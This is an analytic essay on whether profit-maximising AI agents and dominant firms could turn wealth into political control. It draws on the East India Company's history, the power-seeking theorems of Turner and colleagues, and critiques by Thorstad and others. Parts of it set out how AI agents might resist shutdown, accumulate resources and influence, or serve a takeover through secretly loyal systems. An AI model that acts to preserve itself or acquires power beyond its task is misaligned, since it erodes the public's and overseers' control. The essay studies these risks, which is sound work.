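# Economic power from AI: how profit-seeking could become power-seeking, and how wealth could become political control

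## What it means for profit-seeking to become power-seeking

Companies exist largely to make money, and people have begun to give the same aim to AI agents. These are AI models that take actions over many steps, such as ordering stock or sending email, with little human input. Some researchers, and at least one head of a leading AI company, worry about where that aim leads once AI does much of the work in an economy. They argue that systems that pursue profit tend to acquire power because power is profitable. In their view, a company or country that AI has made dominant could then turn its wealth into control over political decisions, until a small group makes the important choices and everyone else has little say. Writers on the subject call this concentration of power.

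Power-seeking here means acquiring resources or control over people beyond what a task needs. The argument does not depend on anyone setting out to rule. A delivery firm buys vans to deliver parcels. If it also pays for a friendly candidate's council campaign so that the council will keep rival depots out of town, it has gone beyond that task, even though both expenses serve its profits.

### Power as means and power as control

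Power is the ability to bring about what one wants. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, draw on the sociologist Max Weber to add that a powerful actor can do this even when others resist. Their definition covers two kinds of power that ordinary speech often doesn't distinguish. One is having means, such as money, computing, skills and options, and the other is being able to decide what other people, firms or governments do even when they object. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses the philosophical terms "power-to" for the first and "power-over" for the second.

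The delivery firm can gain means without gaining control. Suppose it has one van and buys a second. It can now carry twice as many parcels, but shops can still hire another carrier, its drivers can still leave for other jobs, and the council owes it nothing. Its customers are probably better off. Now suppose every other carrier in the region closes. The firm still has the same two vans, but it can tell a shop to change its opening hours or lose its deliveries, and the shop has to comply because it has no other carrier to use.

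Economists long treated every firm as if it were in the position of the two-van carrier. *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (Zingales, 2017) traces this view to the mid-twentieth century, when theorists held that a firm in a perfectly competitive industry has no more authority over anyone than a party to an ordinary market contract. Zingales accepts this for standard goods with many buyers and sellers, but it fails for something like a customised machine. Before signing, the buyer can choose among many manufacturers. Once production has begun, the buyer cannot easily get the machine elsewhere and the manufacturer cannot easily sell it to anyone else. No contract covers every event, so the two sides bargain over whatever it left out, and the side better able to wait gets the terms it wants.

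The distinction between power as means and power as control matters because only a gain in control requires someone else to lose. When a researcher gets rich by finding a cure for cancer, other people gain health and options too. Bales points out that a quick version of the AI argument is invalid because it confuses the two senses. The argument is that AI systems will gain power, and that people will therefore lose it, since one party's gain is another's loss. The familiar claim that power is an instrumental goal (something pursued because it helps to reach something else), useful for almost any goal, is about power as means.

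A further argument is needed to show that seeking means leads to seeking control, and Bales offers two. The first is that some resources are scarce, so one party's acquisition leaves less for others. The second is that a party with ample means may use them to control others, either to direct their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales also doubts these arguments because force invites retaliation, and trade often takes fewer resources to get what others can provide. Companies normally get things done by paying people, so the interesting cases are those where control is more profitable than trade.

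### Instructed, trained or selected

A system can come to seek profit in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

A person or an AI may seek profit simply because someone told them to, as when a shop owner tells an AI agent to maximise takings or shareholders tell a manager to raise returns. Whoever gave the instruction can withdraw it or attach conditions.

Developers train a model by adjusting it, over many trials, towards behaviour that scores well. If the score is money earned, the model may develop profit-making habits that nobody wrote down, and a new instruction may not remove them.

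Under market selection, more profitable firms and methods grow and others shrink, whatever anyone intends and without any instruction or training run. Zingales recounts how economists used this process to explain why firms maximise profit. Competition drives out inefficient firms. Where competition is weak, a raider can buy a badly run listed company, fix it and resell it at a gain, so managers who neglect profit lose their jobs. The pressure is weaker in practice than in textbooks (Zingales complains that hostile takeovers of large American corporations have all but disappeared). Where it operates, persuading one company to hold back achieves little because a less scrupulous rival can take its customers, so rules that bind every competitor are more likely to work.

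How far a system goes in pursuit of profit also depends on how broad its goal is. Bales contrasts two stock-trading systems. One aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. The other has to advise, within the next minute, on whether to make a particular trade. The first goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and to treat even minor interference as a threat, while the second gives it almost none. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop broad goals, and he guesses that they will not seek power insatiably. An ordinary share company looks closer to the first system. Its pursuit of profit has no target and no end date, so the limits have to come from law, its charter or its customers.

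### The argument in four steps

1. **AI concentrates income.** As AI does more of the work, money moves from workers to owners of capital, and among owners to the few who control the best systems.
2. **Power is useful to systems optimised for profit.** They therefore tend to acquire more of it than their tasks need.
3. **Economic dominance becomes political control.** A company or country is dominant when its share of output, or of some essential input, is so large that others cannot easily do without it.
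4. **The result is hard to reverse.** Those who lose their say have no realistic way to get it back.

Any one of the four steps can fail even if the others hold. Income might concentrate in companies that stay out of politics, or a company might capture a government and lose it again at the next election. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that evidence for one step in such a chain does not automatically support the whole chain. If each step had a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all four would hold about 24% of the time.

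*Extreme power concentration*, a profile from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on which problems to work on, gives the usual reasoning for the step about income. About half of world GDP, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, and automation could redirect much of that sum. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the profile, explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours that a billionaire who wants more work done today has to find willing people with the right skills, and that very large organisations become unwieldy. With AI, the billionaire could simply buy more computing power and run more copies of the same worker. Meanwhile, most people would lose the one asset that nobody could previously take from them, the labour they can sell or withhold.

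The US labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers and not to owners of capital, has fallen as this would suggest, but AI is a poor explanation for most of the fall. In nonfarm business, the share fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). It dropped to 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). However, the share was 63.9% in early 2000 and has mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010, so most of the fall since 2000 happened before 2010. The economist Gregory Daco also says that the surprising productivity gains in the US economy so far predate AI (cited in Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*).

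The labour share also covers only half of what the step asserts, because it measures how income is divided between workers and owners, not whether a handful of owners are pulling away from the rest. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, calls where the gains from automation go a hard economic question that depends on how several markets respond to price. If many firms sell equally good AI, competition could pass much of the gain to their customers. Governments can also change the outcome. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) starts from an economy with no policy intervention and works out how different redistribution proposals would change who receives income, in scenarios ranging from AI as a mere tool to the automation of every essential task.

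How useful power is to a profit-maximiser is partly a mathematical question and partly an experimental one. Ordinary firms already seek power in a mild form. Zingales observes that most firms protect their advantage through innovation, lobbying or both. He sees little to worry about as long as most of the effort goes into innovation, but the trouble starts when lobbying is more profitable.

Zingales proposes that economic dominance can become political control through a "Medici vicious circle", in which money buys political power, which then brings in more money. He names it after the rich family that took over the government of Florence. Market power strengthens this circle because it gives a firm more to lose from hostile politicians, and so more need for influence, while also making that influence easier to get. Where outright bribes are illegal, for example, a firm can hint to officials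 at well-paid jobs later on, but the hint is credible only if the firm is likely to survive. Zingales notes that at the height of the 2008 financial crisis, offers from Citigroup were not very credible because the bank might fail, while JPMorgan Chase kept its standing.

Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in the essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population. Without that leverage, a small, very rich group could steer government policy through its influence alone. John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2% of US GDP in the late nineteenth century, which would be about $600 billion today. Amodei puts Elon Musk's at roughly $700 billion, before most of AI's economic effect has arrived. These figures don't show how much control such a fortune buys. *How to Count AIs* answers that people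 will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

American history offers some support for that answer, and it bears on whether concentration can be reversed. Zingales describes the political power of big business at the end of the nineteenth century as overwhelming. Congress then barred corporations from giving directly to federal candidates in 1907, strengthened antitrust law in 1914, and broke up banking and utility empires in the 1930s. 80,000 Hours and Stead and Hobbs both argue that AI could remove the checks on power that make such reversals possible. Strikes don't work if nobody needs the strikers' labour. Heads of state have always depended on officers and officials who could turn on them, and company heads on boards and senior staff who could do the same. Loyal AI systems could replace those people. Much of the disagreement about whether concentration would be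 permanent is therefore about how completely AI will replace human work, since partial automation would leave many of these checks in place.

### The economic route, and where things stand now

The 80,000 Hours profile describes three routes to extreme concentration of power, and wealth is only one of them. A group might seize an existing institution, for instance by building military AI systems that are secretly loyal to it. Economic forces might make some actors so rich that they can easily influence or bypass governments. Or most people might lose the ability to understand what is happening and organise against it, because of secrecy, the speed of change, or AI advisers that favour the companies that built them. According to the profile, the three routes reinforce each other, and experts disagree about which matters most.

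The nine cases below cover only the economic route. The profile describes three scenarios on this route, all of which it calls "quite speculative". Governments could draw most of their revenue from AI companies and lose their self-interested reason to serve citizens. A company or country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. A leader in AI could claim the resources of outer space.

They are also far from the current situation. By the profile's figures, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%. Walmart, the largest company by revenue, takes in $680 billion against a world GDP of $110 trillion, or about 0.6%. That overstates its share, since revenue includes what Walmart pays its suppliers and GDP does not count the same goods twice. The figure for countries is rougher, since Amodei's numbers imply a US economy of about $30 trillion, or about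 27% of the same world total.

Experts nonetheless rank the danger high. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 risks from AI. Power centralisation ranked fourth for expected severity over five years, scoring 3.47 on a five-point scale, while the top three risks each scored 3.49. The experts gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are, and 11% if they make pragmatic efforts to reduce the risk. When all the experts named their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

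The 18% figure is evidence of serious concern among people who study the subject, not an estimate of the chance that all four steps will hold. The category also covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert who worried mainly about inequality would have raised the score. A financial loss above $100 billion counted as catastrophic, as did a million deaths or the global collapse of democracy. Only experts who claimed knowledge of a given risk rated its severity. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do.

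Sienicki and Sienicki's more basic objection is that concentration alone does not establish that catastrophe, or even permanent disempowerment, will follow. Someone who predicts either has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why checks such as courts, elections and rival institutions fail to stop it. They also don't regard wide dispersal as automatically safe, since powerful AI in many hands is harder to monitor. 80,000 Hours concedes that a sole AI developer would have no competitor pushing it to skimp on safety, but still judges extreme concentration likely to be bad.

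## The East India Company: a trading firm that came to rule

The English East India Company is the best-known example of a business that turned into a government. London merchants founded it in 1600 to buy spices in Asia. It later dealt in Indian textiles, tea and opium, and by the early nineteenth century it ruled much of India with an army larger than Britain's. Each step toward rule had a commercial reason. At first the Company wanted to protect its goods and keep out competitors, and it came to value tax revenue for its own sake only later.

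### Forts and soldiers to protect trade

The Company's charter of 31 December 1600, listed among the English state papers on British History Online, barred other English merchants from trading east of the Cape of Good Hope without the Company's licence for fifteen years. It also let the Company make laws and punish offenders, so from the start the Company's profits depended partly on powers granted by the Crown.

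The Crown kept delegating more of its powers to the Company. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022) traces how the Company's powers grew, using the records of 16,740 meetings of its directors and shareholders. The Company could raise its own forces and make peace with non-Christian rulers from 1661, govern Bombay from 1669 and mint money from 1677. European rulers granted such powers because they got distant trade and conquest without having to finance or direct them.

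A trading post full of silver and cloth was an obvious target for a European rival or a hostile prince, so walls and guards were an ordinary business expense. Before the 1740s, the Company kept only a few hundred soldiers in each of its garrisons at Madras, Bombay and Calcutta, according to Marshall's *The Origins of British Empire in India* (1996).

Forts also gave the Company a reason to defend its monopoly, since unlicensed traders could use the routes it protected without paying for them. In 1682 it sued one such trader, Thomas Sandys, and had the Admiralty stop his ship on the Thames. Sandys argued that the monopoly was void. The Company answered that it, not the Crown, maintained the forts, forces and diplomacy that made trade with Asia possible. The Company won, but the court based its decision on the king's authority over trade, not on anything the Company had built.

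By then some directors already wanted tax revenue. In 1689 they wrote to their council in Bombay that revenue mattered as much as trade because it "must make us a nation in India". Without revenue, they thought, they could trade only where nobody powerful cared to stop them. This was more a wish than a plan, because the Company still needed permission to trade from the Mughal emperors, who ruled most of India.

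### Bengal, where taxes became the business

The Company had set up a post at Calcutta, in Bengal, by 1690. It obtained a trade licence from the emperor in 1717, and a decade later Bengal's exports made up 70% of the Company's trade. Marshall points out that the Company's own exports then levelled off, while the private trade of its employees kept growing. These employees borrowed from Indian merchants, claimed exemption from the customs duties of the nawab, the provincial ruler, and interfered in trades over which he had granted monopolies. Calcutta grew so fast that a large part of Bengal's commercial wealth was moving beyond the nawab's reach.

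Further south, armies had been a cost of protecting trade, but companies could now hire them out at a profit. From 1749 the French raised troops for Indian rulers and received large grants of tax revenue in return. The British did the same for a rival ruler.

The quarrel in Bengal turned into war in 1756, when a new nawab, Siraj-ud-daula, took Calcutta after the Company rejected his ultimatum. Robert Clive, a Company officer, recaptured the city and defeated the nawab at Plassey in June 1757. Clive had about 2,000 Indian soldiers and 900 Europeans against some 50,000 men, but the Company had hired out its troops to conspirators among the nawab's own commanders. Their leader, Mir Jafar, became the next nawab.

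After the victory, Clive received £2.5 million from the Bengal treasury for the Company and £160,000 for himself, according to the Journal of the American Revolution's *The East India Company and Parliament’s “Fateful Decision” of 1767* (2019). Marshall adds that the army and the navy each had about £275,000 to distribute.

For a few years the Company ruled through nawabs it had installed, and it replaced them when they proved inconvenient. One of them fought back in alliance with the Mughal emperor, and the Company beat them both at Buxar in 1764. In the settlement of 1765 the emperor gave the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect Bengal's taxes and run its civil administration. Marshall reckons that this brought some 20 million people under British rule and yielded a revenue of about £3 million. Clive had made the commercial case to the directors. "We must indeed become the Nabobs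 ourselves in Fact, if not in Name", he told them, arguing that this was the only way for the Company to secure riches and stability.

The firm had been shipping silver to India to pay for its cargoes, but now it could buy them with tax revenue from Bengal. That revenue also paid for the army, which protected the trade and enforced tax collection. Once the trade depended on this revenue, giving up territory meant giving up trading profits as well.

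Adam Smith thought this arrangement was bad for the people who lived under it. *The Wealth of Nations*, as quoted in *Slopaganda* (2025), calls a company that is both merchant and sovereign "a strange absurdity". As a ruler, such a company shares its subjects' interest in a prosperous country, but as a merchant it has the opposite interest, presumably because it gains by buying their goods cheaply. Critics of the Company's rule cite evidence that fits Smith's complaint, including monopolies that forced down weavers' earnings. *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled* (2026), an essay by the historian William Dalrymple, estimates that the Bengal famine of 1770 killed perhaps a fifth of the population and blames the Company's negligence for making it worse.

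Clive told Parliament in 1769 that the Company had 50,000 soldiers and took in between £5 million and £6 million a year. That revenue figure is well above Marshall's for 1765, and Clive, whose fame rested on Bengal, had reason to overstate it. But it also predates many of the Company's conquests, so revenue at the Company's height was probably larger still. By 1803 the army had grown to about 200,000 men, according to Dalrymple, roughly twice the size of the British army. ThePrint gives a figure of 260,000 without specifying the year.

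### Influence in London

The Company's charter came from the Crown, and later from Parliament, so it also had to protect its political position in Britain. In 1693 investigators discovered that it had been using its own shares to buy influence with ministers and members of Parliament. It then backed friendly candidates, much as American railway companies and trusts later did. Dalrymple says that more than a fifth of its directors sat in Parliament at some point, and that about 40% of members of Parliament held its stock. Several employees who had made fortunes in India came home, bought large estates and entered Parliament themselves.

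The Company's role in the public finances probably gave it more leverage than any bribe. In 1756 the directors reminded a minister that customs duties on Asian goods brought the government four times what the Company paid its shareholders. Britain fought its wars on borrowed money, and the great trading companies had lent to the state and helped to manage its debt. Marshall explains that if one of them failed, the government's own credit was in danger. In 1767 the Company also agreed to pay the state £400,000 a year, and in return Parliament did not challenge the Company's claim to Bengal's revenue.

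The Company's economic dominance gave it political influence, but its allies could only soften and delay state action against it, not prevent it. Members of Parliament who owned stock had a motive to protect the Company, though they may not always have voted for it. In the early 1770s, the Commons voted by a wide margin that territory conquered by British subjects belonged to the Crown. The same Parliament then cleared Clive of wrongdoing and put off deciding who owned Bengal.

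### How the state took control

Parliament got its chance to intervene in 1772, when the Company ran out of money seven years after gaining the right to collect taxes in one of the richest provinces in Asia. Wars and corruption had drained its funds, and Dutch smugglers had taken its tea trade in America. A banking crisis that summer made borrowing harder, and the directors asked the government for a rescue.

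In 1773 the government lent the Company about £1.4 million, with conditions. The Regulating Act put a governor-general over the Company's territories, with Parliament involved in the appointment. The directors protested that they would rather do without the money, since control of appointments was their only real way to control events so far away. Lord North, the prime minister, left the Company's trading monopoly in place because it was the main means of bringing India's wealth to Britain. While imposing these controls, Parliament also tried to keep the Company solvent by passing the Tea Act, which helped it sell its unsold tea in America and provoked the Boston Tea Party.

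The India Act of 1784 created a board of six commissioners to supervise the Company, gave the British government the final say and forbade "schemes of conquest and extension of dominion". The first governor-general, Warren Hastings, kept fighting wars on his own authority. The politician Edmund Burke led his impeachment, but the House of Lords acquitted Hastings after a trial that opened in 1788 and lasted seven years.

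The ban on conquest failed, and more control from London did not lead to less expansion. By the figures above, the army grew fourfold between 1769 and 1803. Marshall argues that Britain's finances had become so entangled with India that ministers approved new conquests they disliked whenever refusing seemed to put existing territory at risk.

Parliament had more success in taking away the Company's trade. In 1813 it opened commerce with India to other British merchants, and in 1833 it ended the Company's remaining monopoly, on trade with China. The Company then stopped trading but continued to administer territory. The uprising of 1857 killed hundreds of thousands of people. The following year the Crown took over the Company's possessions and army, and what was left of the firm closed in 1874.

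The transfer took 85 years, counting from the Regulating Act. It shows that a state can recover powers it has lent to a company, even one with a bigger army than its own. Britain had advantages that other governments might lack. The Company's owners and directors lived in London under British law, and the firm came back to Parliament for money and to renew its privileges. The people the Company had conquered did not regain any say in how they were governed. Dalrymple writes that after 1858 Britain went on exploiting India for its own benefit much as before.

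### Company policy or private gain?

Historians disagree about who wanted the conquests. Marshall argues that the directors did not. When they sent more soldiers to India in the 1740s, they ordered them to be used only for defence, and they repeatedly warned their employees against acquiring territory. They could not see how commercial gains would ever cover the cost of a war. But a letter took about five months to reach India and the reply another five, and the governors and officers there could start and finish a war in that time. They also had private reasons to fight. Indian rulers who hired the Company's troops had to reward the officers handsomely, and the fall of Siraj-ud-daula removed the restraints on the employees' private trade within Bengal.

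Welsch (2010), in *Forging the Conqueror’s Sword*, accepts that this has long been the usual view but thinks few historians ask why the employees took up imperial ambitions. Explanations based on great individuals or on wars imported from Europe don't account for why the first conquests came in Bengal, or why they began in 1756. Dawn's *A new look at the Plassey conspiracy* offers a commercial answer, tracing the plot against the nawab to the Company men's fear for their trade as well as to discontented bankers and nobles at court.

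Srivastava doubts that the directors were as reluctant as is usually claimed. She cites the letter of 1689 and the directors' behaviour once they had Bengal. In 1767 they insisted that the government had no claim to a share of Bengal's tax revenue, and in 1773 they defended their powers there as their own rights.

These accounts mostly concern different decades, so they conflict less than they seem to. The directors of the 1750s probably did not want a war in Bengal, but their successors kept the proceeds and fought to hold on to them. As Marshall puts it, official policy opposed the conquests but never reversed them. So the firm told its people to stay out of politics, but its rewards went to those who disobeyed.

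The Company's history complicates the claim that profit-seeking systems acquire power because power is profitable. Plassey enriched Clive and his officers almost at once, but it is much less clear that the shareholders gained, since their company needed rescuing fifteen years later. A firm can evidently keep gaining power without being better off for it, provided that the people making its decisions benefit.

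### What the case needed

Several conditions behind the Company's rise are rare today, including its legal right to wage war and its headquarters' inability to supervise it. It is less clear whether the Company also needed weak states to exploit. Older histories describe eighteenth-century India as sliding into anarchy as the Mughal empire broke up, with the British filling the gap. Marshall reports that many historians now see the successor states, including Bengal, as effective governments that collected taxes in cash and borrowed from sophisticated bankers. On this view, the Company prospered because it could take over a working state. It kept the nawabs' tax collectors and recruited from the same pool of soldiers. Other scholars, especially in India, reject much of this account and describe an armed coup that quickly impoverished Bengal and needed little Indian cooperation.

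Bengal's court was divided, and its army could not yet match well-drilled infantry with field guns. Within a few years Mysore, a state in the south, had adopted European methods and was pressing the British very hard. The Company's military advantage was temporary, but by the time it began to shrink, the Company had Bengal's taxes to pay for the next war.

Several writers have compared the Company with today's technology firms. The political scientist Allison Stanger likens its gradual colonisation of India to the rapid entry of DOGE, the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk led, into American government (summarised in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). *The Invisible Charter* draws a parallel between the Company's path from trade to government and what happens in countries that come to rely on AI systems they can neither inspect nor replace. Dalrymple goes furthest, writing that the big technology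 companies are in many ways already as powerful as the Company at its height. Part of the evidence for this is that Nvidia, which makes AI chips, has a market value of over $5 trillion, about the size of Germany's GDP. That comparison is a poor measure of power, because market value reflects all the profits investors expect in future, while GDP counts a single year's output.

Dalrymple acknowledges that these firms have no standing armies and have conquered no territory. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) says that they may lack the Company's economic and military power, but that their cultural and political influence is arguably greater. The lack of armies matters much more to the comparison with Bengal, where the Company won its tax revenue by force, than to the comparison with London. The Company had no troops to use against Parliament, yet it still got a rescue, a favourable tea law and decades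 of delay.

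## The theorems on power-seeking, applied to a profit-maximiser

The East India Company's conquests owed much to the ambitions of particular men. Some AI researchers argue that a capable AI system would seek power without any such ambition, because power helps with almost every goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this case in 2008, predicting that advanced systems would show certain "basic drives" unless someone explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the idea instrumental convergence. He argued that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things because they help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.

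Survival is an example, since an agent with a goal about the future can usually do more to achieve it if it still exists. Acquiring resources is another. Bostrom imagines a system whose only goal is to calculate the decimal places of pi. Ruling people is not part of that goal, but more computers would let the system calculate more digits, and people who might switch it off would be obstacles.

Bostrom added qualifications that matter for companies. Resources may not be worth acquiring if an agent cannot get them cheaply, cannot turn them into anything useful, or must compete for them with agents of similar strength. Most businesses face both high costs and capable rivals.

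### Power as the value of open options

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turns part of this argument into theorems. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. At each step the agent is in one of a finite number of states, such as positions in a board game. It takes an action, which leads to another state, sometimes partly by chance. Each state has a reward, a number that measures how good it is for the agent to be there.

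The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. If γ is 0.5, a reward one step away counts half as much as a reward now, and a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy yields the largest possible total of discounted rewards.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many different goals. They write it in capitals to separate it from the everyday word:

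POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

R is a reward function, which assigns a reward to every state, and V(s, γ) is the best discounted total the agent can achieve under R when it starts in state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent did not choose that state. E is the average over reward functions. The fraction in front turns a total into a reward per step.

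If rewards are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that can pick between two such states has 2/3, and one that can pick among three has 3/4, because the more random numbers there are to choose from, the higher the best one is on average.

Suppose the delivery firm from earlier can sign a permanent contract with customer A today, or hold off at no cost and then choose among customers B, C and D. The firm knows what each contract would pay, but an outside observer doesn't and treats the four payoffs as independent draws from the same distribution. Ignoring ties, each customer is then equally likely to be the best of the four, so holding off is the better action with probability 3/4. Counting gives the same answer, since the highest payoff goes to B, C or D in 18 of the 24 ways to match four different payoffs to four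 customers.

The theorems generalise this kind of counting. Suppose one action opens up a set of futures that contains, once the states are relabelled, a copy of the whole set that a second action opens up. Suppose also that the agent can't reach either set by another route. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any reward function, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among the states favour the first action as favour the second. In the same sense, the first action tends to lead to more POWER.

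It follows that staying on is optimal under most reward functions for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, because a switched-off agent stays in a single state while a running agent can usually reach many. In Pac-Man, a player who dies gets one "game over" screen, but a survivor can still reach thousands of other lasting situations. Survival is therefore optimal under most reward functions, including ones that look nothing like the game's real score.

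An optimal agent doesn't always seek more POWER. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action keeps three outcomes within reach and another keeps only two of them. The first action has the higher POWER, 3/4 against 2/3, but it is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour unless the extra outcome is the best one. They also say they don't yet understand when seeking POWER takes power away from others. They conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but the theorems cover only the agent's own options.

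Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a similar result with fewer assumptions about the agent's goals and surroundings. Tarsney defines an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If one option widens that range in every direction, as extra money roughly does, an agent with random goals will almost certainly take it and will accept at least a small risk to get it. However, most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then it is often impossible to say which option gives more power without knowing the agent's goals. Tarsney expects the theory to predict behaviour better for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, because an agent that could bring about anything could achieve its goals at least as well as it could in any other position.

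### When the goal is profit

All these theorems deal with agents whose goals the observer doesn't know. With a profit-maximiser, the observer knows the goal and can ask directly which kinds of power serve that goal.

Money is a profit-maximiser's goal, so no theorem is needed to show that it will seek money. The pi calculator, by contrast, would seek money to buy computers. The argument that a profit-maximiser will try to survive is nearly as simple, since a business has to exist to earn its future profits. The exception is a firm whose assets would sell for more than those profits are worth, and owners do close such firms.

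Control over other people is a different matter, because a profit-maximiser has no use for it except to make money. It will buy influence over a government only if the expected gain exceeds the cost and the expected penalties:

rise in the chance of success × value of success > cost + chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

Suppose a rule will cost a company $10 billion, and $100 million of lobbying and campaign money would raise the chance of removing the rule by 2 percentage points. The expected gain is 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million, which is twice the amount spent. The spending has a 98% chance of changing nothing, but a firm that maximises expected profit should still pay. If the spending also carries a 5% chance of a scandal that costs $2 billion in fines and lost customers, the expected penalty is another $100 million, and the company only breaks even.

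The result also depends on how many firms share the benefit. If the $10 billion cost falls evenly on ten rivals, a firm that spends $100 million on its own can expect to gain only $20 million, so none of them will do it. They could split the bill through a trade association, but each would rather let the others pay. A single dominant company would collect the whole $200 million, so economic dominance can make influence profitable even if it doesn't make it cheaper.

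The condition implies that the company should stop spending once another $100 million buys less than 1 percentage point, because further spending loses money. But that point can move. A company that has gained influence over the officials who investigate it faces smaller penalties the next time, while one that has alarmed the public may face larger ones. Whether early influence makes later influence cheaper or more expensive probably matters more than the return on any single purchase. The 2026 US elections offer some evidence on how much, if at all, political money changes outcomes.

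Crawford (2023), who writes about technology and progress, bases an objection on costs of this kind. Bostrom had described a system that is told to make just 32 paperclips and then keeps acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it has made 32. Crawford answers that nobody has an economic reason to build such a system. The systems that people will pay for have to understand return on investment, and by that standard, turning a planet into paperclip-checking equipment is a terrible plan. Even a real paperclip factory is run for profit, and it would lose profits by flooding the market.

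This is a good reply to the paperclip stories, but it is much less reassuring about lobbying, because a system that understands return on investment would reject the endless checking and approve the $100 million campaign. Crawford expects intelligent systems to show some human failings, such as skirting rules and deceiving others for advantage, and some of those failings are profitable.

The calculation also has to reflect the interests of whoever makes the decision, who may gain at the firm's expense, as Clive did in Bengal. An AI agent scored on this quarter's revenue could likewise make a political deal that loses its owner money next year.

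### Useful to have, rational to pursue

Instrumental convergence matters most as part of a broader argument about AI taking power from humanity. Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gives a leading version of that argument, and Thorstad (2026) sets out its six premises in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The first two are that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. The third is that building agents with the goals people intend will be much harder than building agents that have flawed goals but still look attractive to use. The fourth is that some of these flawed agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways. The last two are that the problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power, and that this loss will be an existential catastrophe.

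The economic argument assumes less than this, because an AI system with no flaw in its goals could still buy influence if its owners wanted it. But both arguments have to move from the claim that power is useful to the claim that someone will seek it, and most of the philosophical criticism concerns that inference.

Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He grants that money would help him with many of his goals, but says he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which may want power without wanting to obliterate every competitor, since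 they may give at least some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects more generally that these scenarios assume an agent with one overriding goal, whereas evolved creatures such as humans have many goals.

A pure profit-maximiser is the one kind of agent this defence doesn't cover. By definition it cares only about money, so it would rob the bank if it could do so without being caught or suffering any other loss. Real companies employ people with scruples, and current AI models at least talk as if they had some. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This shows that the model recognises the moral problem when someone points it out. It is weaker evidence of how an agent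 would behave over a long task with a profit target, which experimenters have tested more directly.

Thorstad's remaining claim, about how far agents will go, is harder to establish even for a pure profit-maximiser. The $10 billion example gives the company no reason to want control over everyone. The best reply is probably that a firm could end up with such control without wanting it. Like the East India Company, it could proceed in steps, buying one rule change after another because each was profitable. This reply still requires showing that the changes together amount to such control, and that the people who lose from them don't resist.

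Thorstad also has three objections specific to Turner and colleagues' theorems. The first is that the theorems show that agents tend to avoid shutdown, but this is worrying mainly if an agent already wants something harmful. An agent could equally avoid shutdown in order to save the whales.

His next objection is that, by the theorem's own logic, the threat would be absurdly easy to fix. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. A defender could answer that any sensible agent would see all these states as more or less the same, but that would concede that the number of states, which the argument about shutdown relied on, was never a good guide to behaviour. The customer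 example has the same weakness. If B, C and D turn out to be one customer under three names, the chance that holding off is best drops from 3/4 to 1/2.

A profit-maximiser would not choose Dreamland, no matter how many states it had, because counting sheep earns nothing. The objection therefore weakens arguments that count options but does not affect the cost-benefit condition.

Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about any actual agent by shuffling its rewards. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but that doesn't mean he nearly became one. His upbringing and capacity to learn made that unlikely, and careful training might do the same for an AI system. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that the theorems leave out the designers, whose choices largely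 determine which goals a system gets. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this, accepting that designers usually try to specify a good reward but warning that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

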